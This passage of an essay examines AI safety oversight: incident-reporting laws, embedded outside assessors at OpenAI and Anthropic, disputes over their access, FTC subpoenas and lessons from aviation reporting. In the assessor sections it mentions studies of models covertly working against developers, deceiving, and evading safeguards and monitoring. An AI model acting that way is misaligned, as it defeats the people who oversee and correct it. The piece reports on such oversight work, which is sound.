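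New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. New York protects individuals through its general labour law instead. That law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who reasonably believe an employer's conduct endangers the public. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

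Signatories of the European code must decide who oversees each serious risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. They have two to 15 days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits an event like the Hugging Face breach better than California's definition does.

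The code's signatories also commit to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about such risks. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office takes anonymous reports directly.

| | What the company must do | What protects the person who reports |
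|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents and internal-use risks, run an anonymous channel | A right for risk staff to sue over retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | General labour law, including for contractors |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | The state's general whistleblower law |
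| European code | Assign responsibility for risks, report incidents, arrange outside evaluation | The company's promise not to retaliate, backed by the EU directive |

Reporting duties, unlike anti-retaliation rules, can affect how staff describe events inside the company. Once staff call an event a critical safety incident, the company has to report it to a regulator by a deadline, so they have a reason to call it an anomaly or an outage until they know more. OpenAI treated the events of 5 July as a security fault. There is no evidence that a reporting deadline influenced this, but a deadline could lead an employee in the same position to choose the milder label.

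California reduced the pressure by exempting incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law, so a company can describe an incident to the state without expecting a journalist to obtain the description. Requiring reports on a fixed schedule, as with the quarterly summaries, should also distort their wording less than requiring them when someone decides an event is serious.

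### How OpenAI's terms for outsiders changed

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed rules of access and publication. OpenAI had used outside testers for years on much tighter terms. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Both the contract terms and the results of tests on unreleased models were OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester who found the conditions too restrictive might not have been free to explain why.

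Outside reviewers have sometimes received written responses to their advice. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI had outsiders review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. The company changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework does not entitle OpenAI's own advisory group to a written response.

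Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its 2026 paper, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It argues that outside evaluators therefore need to see the training runs and how staff respond to alerts.

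In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to ongoing, employee-like access for an embedded team, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI published principles for assessors, which include time to fix a problem before it is published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is common in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It also means that readers may learn of a failure only after the company has dealt with it.

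### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, a company that analyses their internal workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
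| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, no payment, no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

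Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four good choices but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. Contract work is a weaker public check, but it may produce blunter reports, because a team writing for the engineers who will fix a problem has little reason to worry about how a customer would read the report.

Transluce's assessors can't stop anything at OpenAI either, but they can publish. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

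The unredacted report also goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take a dispute there directly. This part of the arrangement bypasses the chain of command the most, because executives can't shorten what the directors receive. If an OpenAI evaluator tells Transluce about a badly designed test, her point could reach the committee without her signing a complaint, but she would have to trust Transluce to understand it and include it.

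Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to return has some of the same incentive to be agreeable as an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on the company for access, which is what an assessor needs most.

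### What staff can tell an assessor

OpenAI controls conversations with its employees more tightly than documents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can talk to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

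The attestation rule has a decent rationale. Employees can be wrong, and an offhand remark about a test could end up in a public report as the company's position. A good investigator would look for a second source even without the rule.

But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team planned a dangerous-capability test and dropped it when the launch date moved. The test never ran, so there are no results for Apollo to find, and unless someone wrote the plan down, Apollo needs OpenAI to attest to it. Asking reveals that somebody talked, and if only three people on the approved list knew about the test, OpenAI can narrow the source to those three. The engineer can work this out before she speaks. The rule therefore works worst for findings that exist only in someone's memory, which are already the hardest to recover.

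Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Access to messages would also help assessors learn about the dropped test, since people often mention a change of plan to a colleague long before anyone puts it in a report.

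If staff knew that outside assessors could search everyone's Slack messages, some would have awkward conversations by phone instead, leaving neither the assessors nor the company with a record. The critics tend to overlook this. The change should be limited because employees already know that their employer can read their messages, but they may be more wary of an outsider who has a right to publish.

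### The argument over access

Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for starting the programme voluntarily but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that a process exists for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

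In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result.

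The November announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints for a first stage, which allows it to start small. But it also promised access to more than one model and to records from monitoring and internal use, and two of the four questions it set for Apollo concern what models do outside training. If Apollo only ever gets access to one part of one model's training, it will have to report that it couldn't assess those two questions.

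Apollo could at least complain in public, which its 2025 predecessors might not have been free to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions of its work as essential to the pilot. Chen's reply shows how using that freedom can hurt an assessor while the company is still deciding how much access to give it. OpenAI's own evaluators will have watched the exchange too, and may draw conclusions about how the company takes criticism.

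### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic came closer to fulfilling its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk.

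Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, model architecture and confidential lawyer–client communications. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

The first result under these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry on this subject in particular. Readers could not check METR's conclusions, though they were told honestly why.

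METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began before the embedded programme, bear more directly on framing because the reviewer can compare the private and public texts. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

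The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence presented an uncertain estimate near a round number as simply below that number. Outsiders normally can't see this kind of softening. It happened between the private report and the public one, so it doesn't show that anyone softened what leadership read. If anything, the writers seem to have kept their doubts in the private report because they could leave them out of the published version.

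Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a building that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The power to withdraw access is the most serious of these problems, and OpenAI has it too. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have a legal right to be in the bank. That right doesn't guarantee independence, since the New York Fed's examiners felt that the banks had won over some of their colleagues.

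Neither programme necessarily changes decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Subpoenas and lawyers

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

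In a deception case, investigators compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Suppose an evaluator writes a memo in March reporting that three of ten testers got past a model's safeguards, and in April the company advertises those safeguards as robust. Her memo becomes the best evidence against the company. The company could avoid this problem by making more modest claims in its advertising, but a manager who has just spent a week collecting documents for a subpoena may be tempted to discourage such memos instead.

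No published evidence shows that the FTC's demands have changed how evaluators write. The demands may give evaluators a reason to write more guardedly, but also a reason to leave existing findings intact, since deleting or disguising a finding after an investigation starts can be a worse offence than the original statement. Guarded writing in future reports is harder to police.

A company can also route sensitive work through its lawyers, as current and former Meta employees alleged that Meta did. American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the protection does not cover the underlying facts. The company could withhold a memo in which an evaluator explained to a lawyer why it worried her that three of ten testers succeeded, but it would still have to disclose the testers' results if asked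 about them.

Legal privilege can make staff franker because they expect few people to read what they write, but it also keeps their memos from people who need them. Sharing a privileged document with outsiders usually risks losing the protection, so lawyers will advise against showing it to an assessor. Lawyer–client communications are also among the categories Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. An assessor could ask how many documents relevant to its questions the company had withheld as privileged, and ask for an explanation if that number rose sharply.

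### What immunity did for aviation

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

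The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year and found that pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So it asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing anything.

The FAA also will not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation they reported to NASA within ten days, provided it involved no crime or accident and the person has no violation on record from the previous five years. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. That number is poor evidence of candour by itself, because a pilot who fears the FAA has noticed a mistake will file for protection, much as banks file suspicious activity reports.

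Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 2001 its parliament made reports from aviation staff confidential and exempted staff who filed them from punishment, except after accidents or for gross negligence. According to Nørbjerg's *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* (2003), the air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from types of events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other, a serious event, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

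Danish aircraft are unlikely to have suddenly flown three times as close, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of these events. But the same law also made it an offence not to report. In terms of the earlier rule for flagging, Denmark both reduced what controllers lose by speaking (*c*) and raised the blame for silence (*L*), and the figures can't separate the two effects.

An AI company could copy parts of this by promising not to penalise an evaluator who admits that she ran a test badly or dropped tasks she should have kept, and by having an outside body receive the reports. Immunity for honest mistakes would do less for an evaluator whose work was sound and whose finding would delay a launch, because she needs protection from her managers' annoyance at the finding rather than from penalties for a mistake.

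Reports would also be harder to anonymize. A report that a pilot misread an approach could come from any of thousands of people, whereas a report about the biology tests on an unreleased model could come from perhaps five. The outside body could protect those five better by combining reports from several companies before publishing, but publication would then come too late for the launch that prompted the report.
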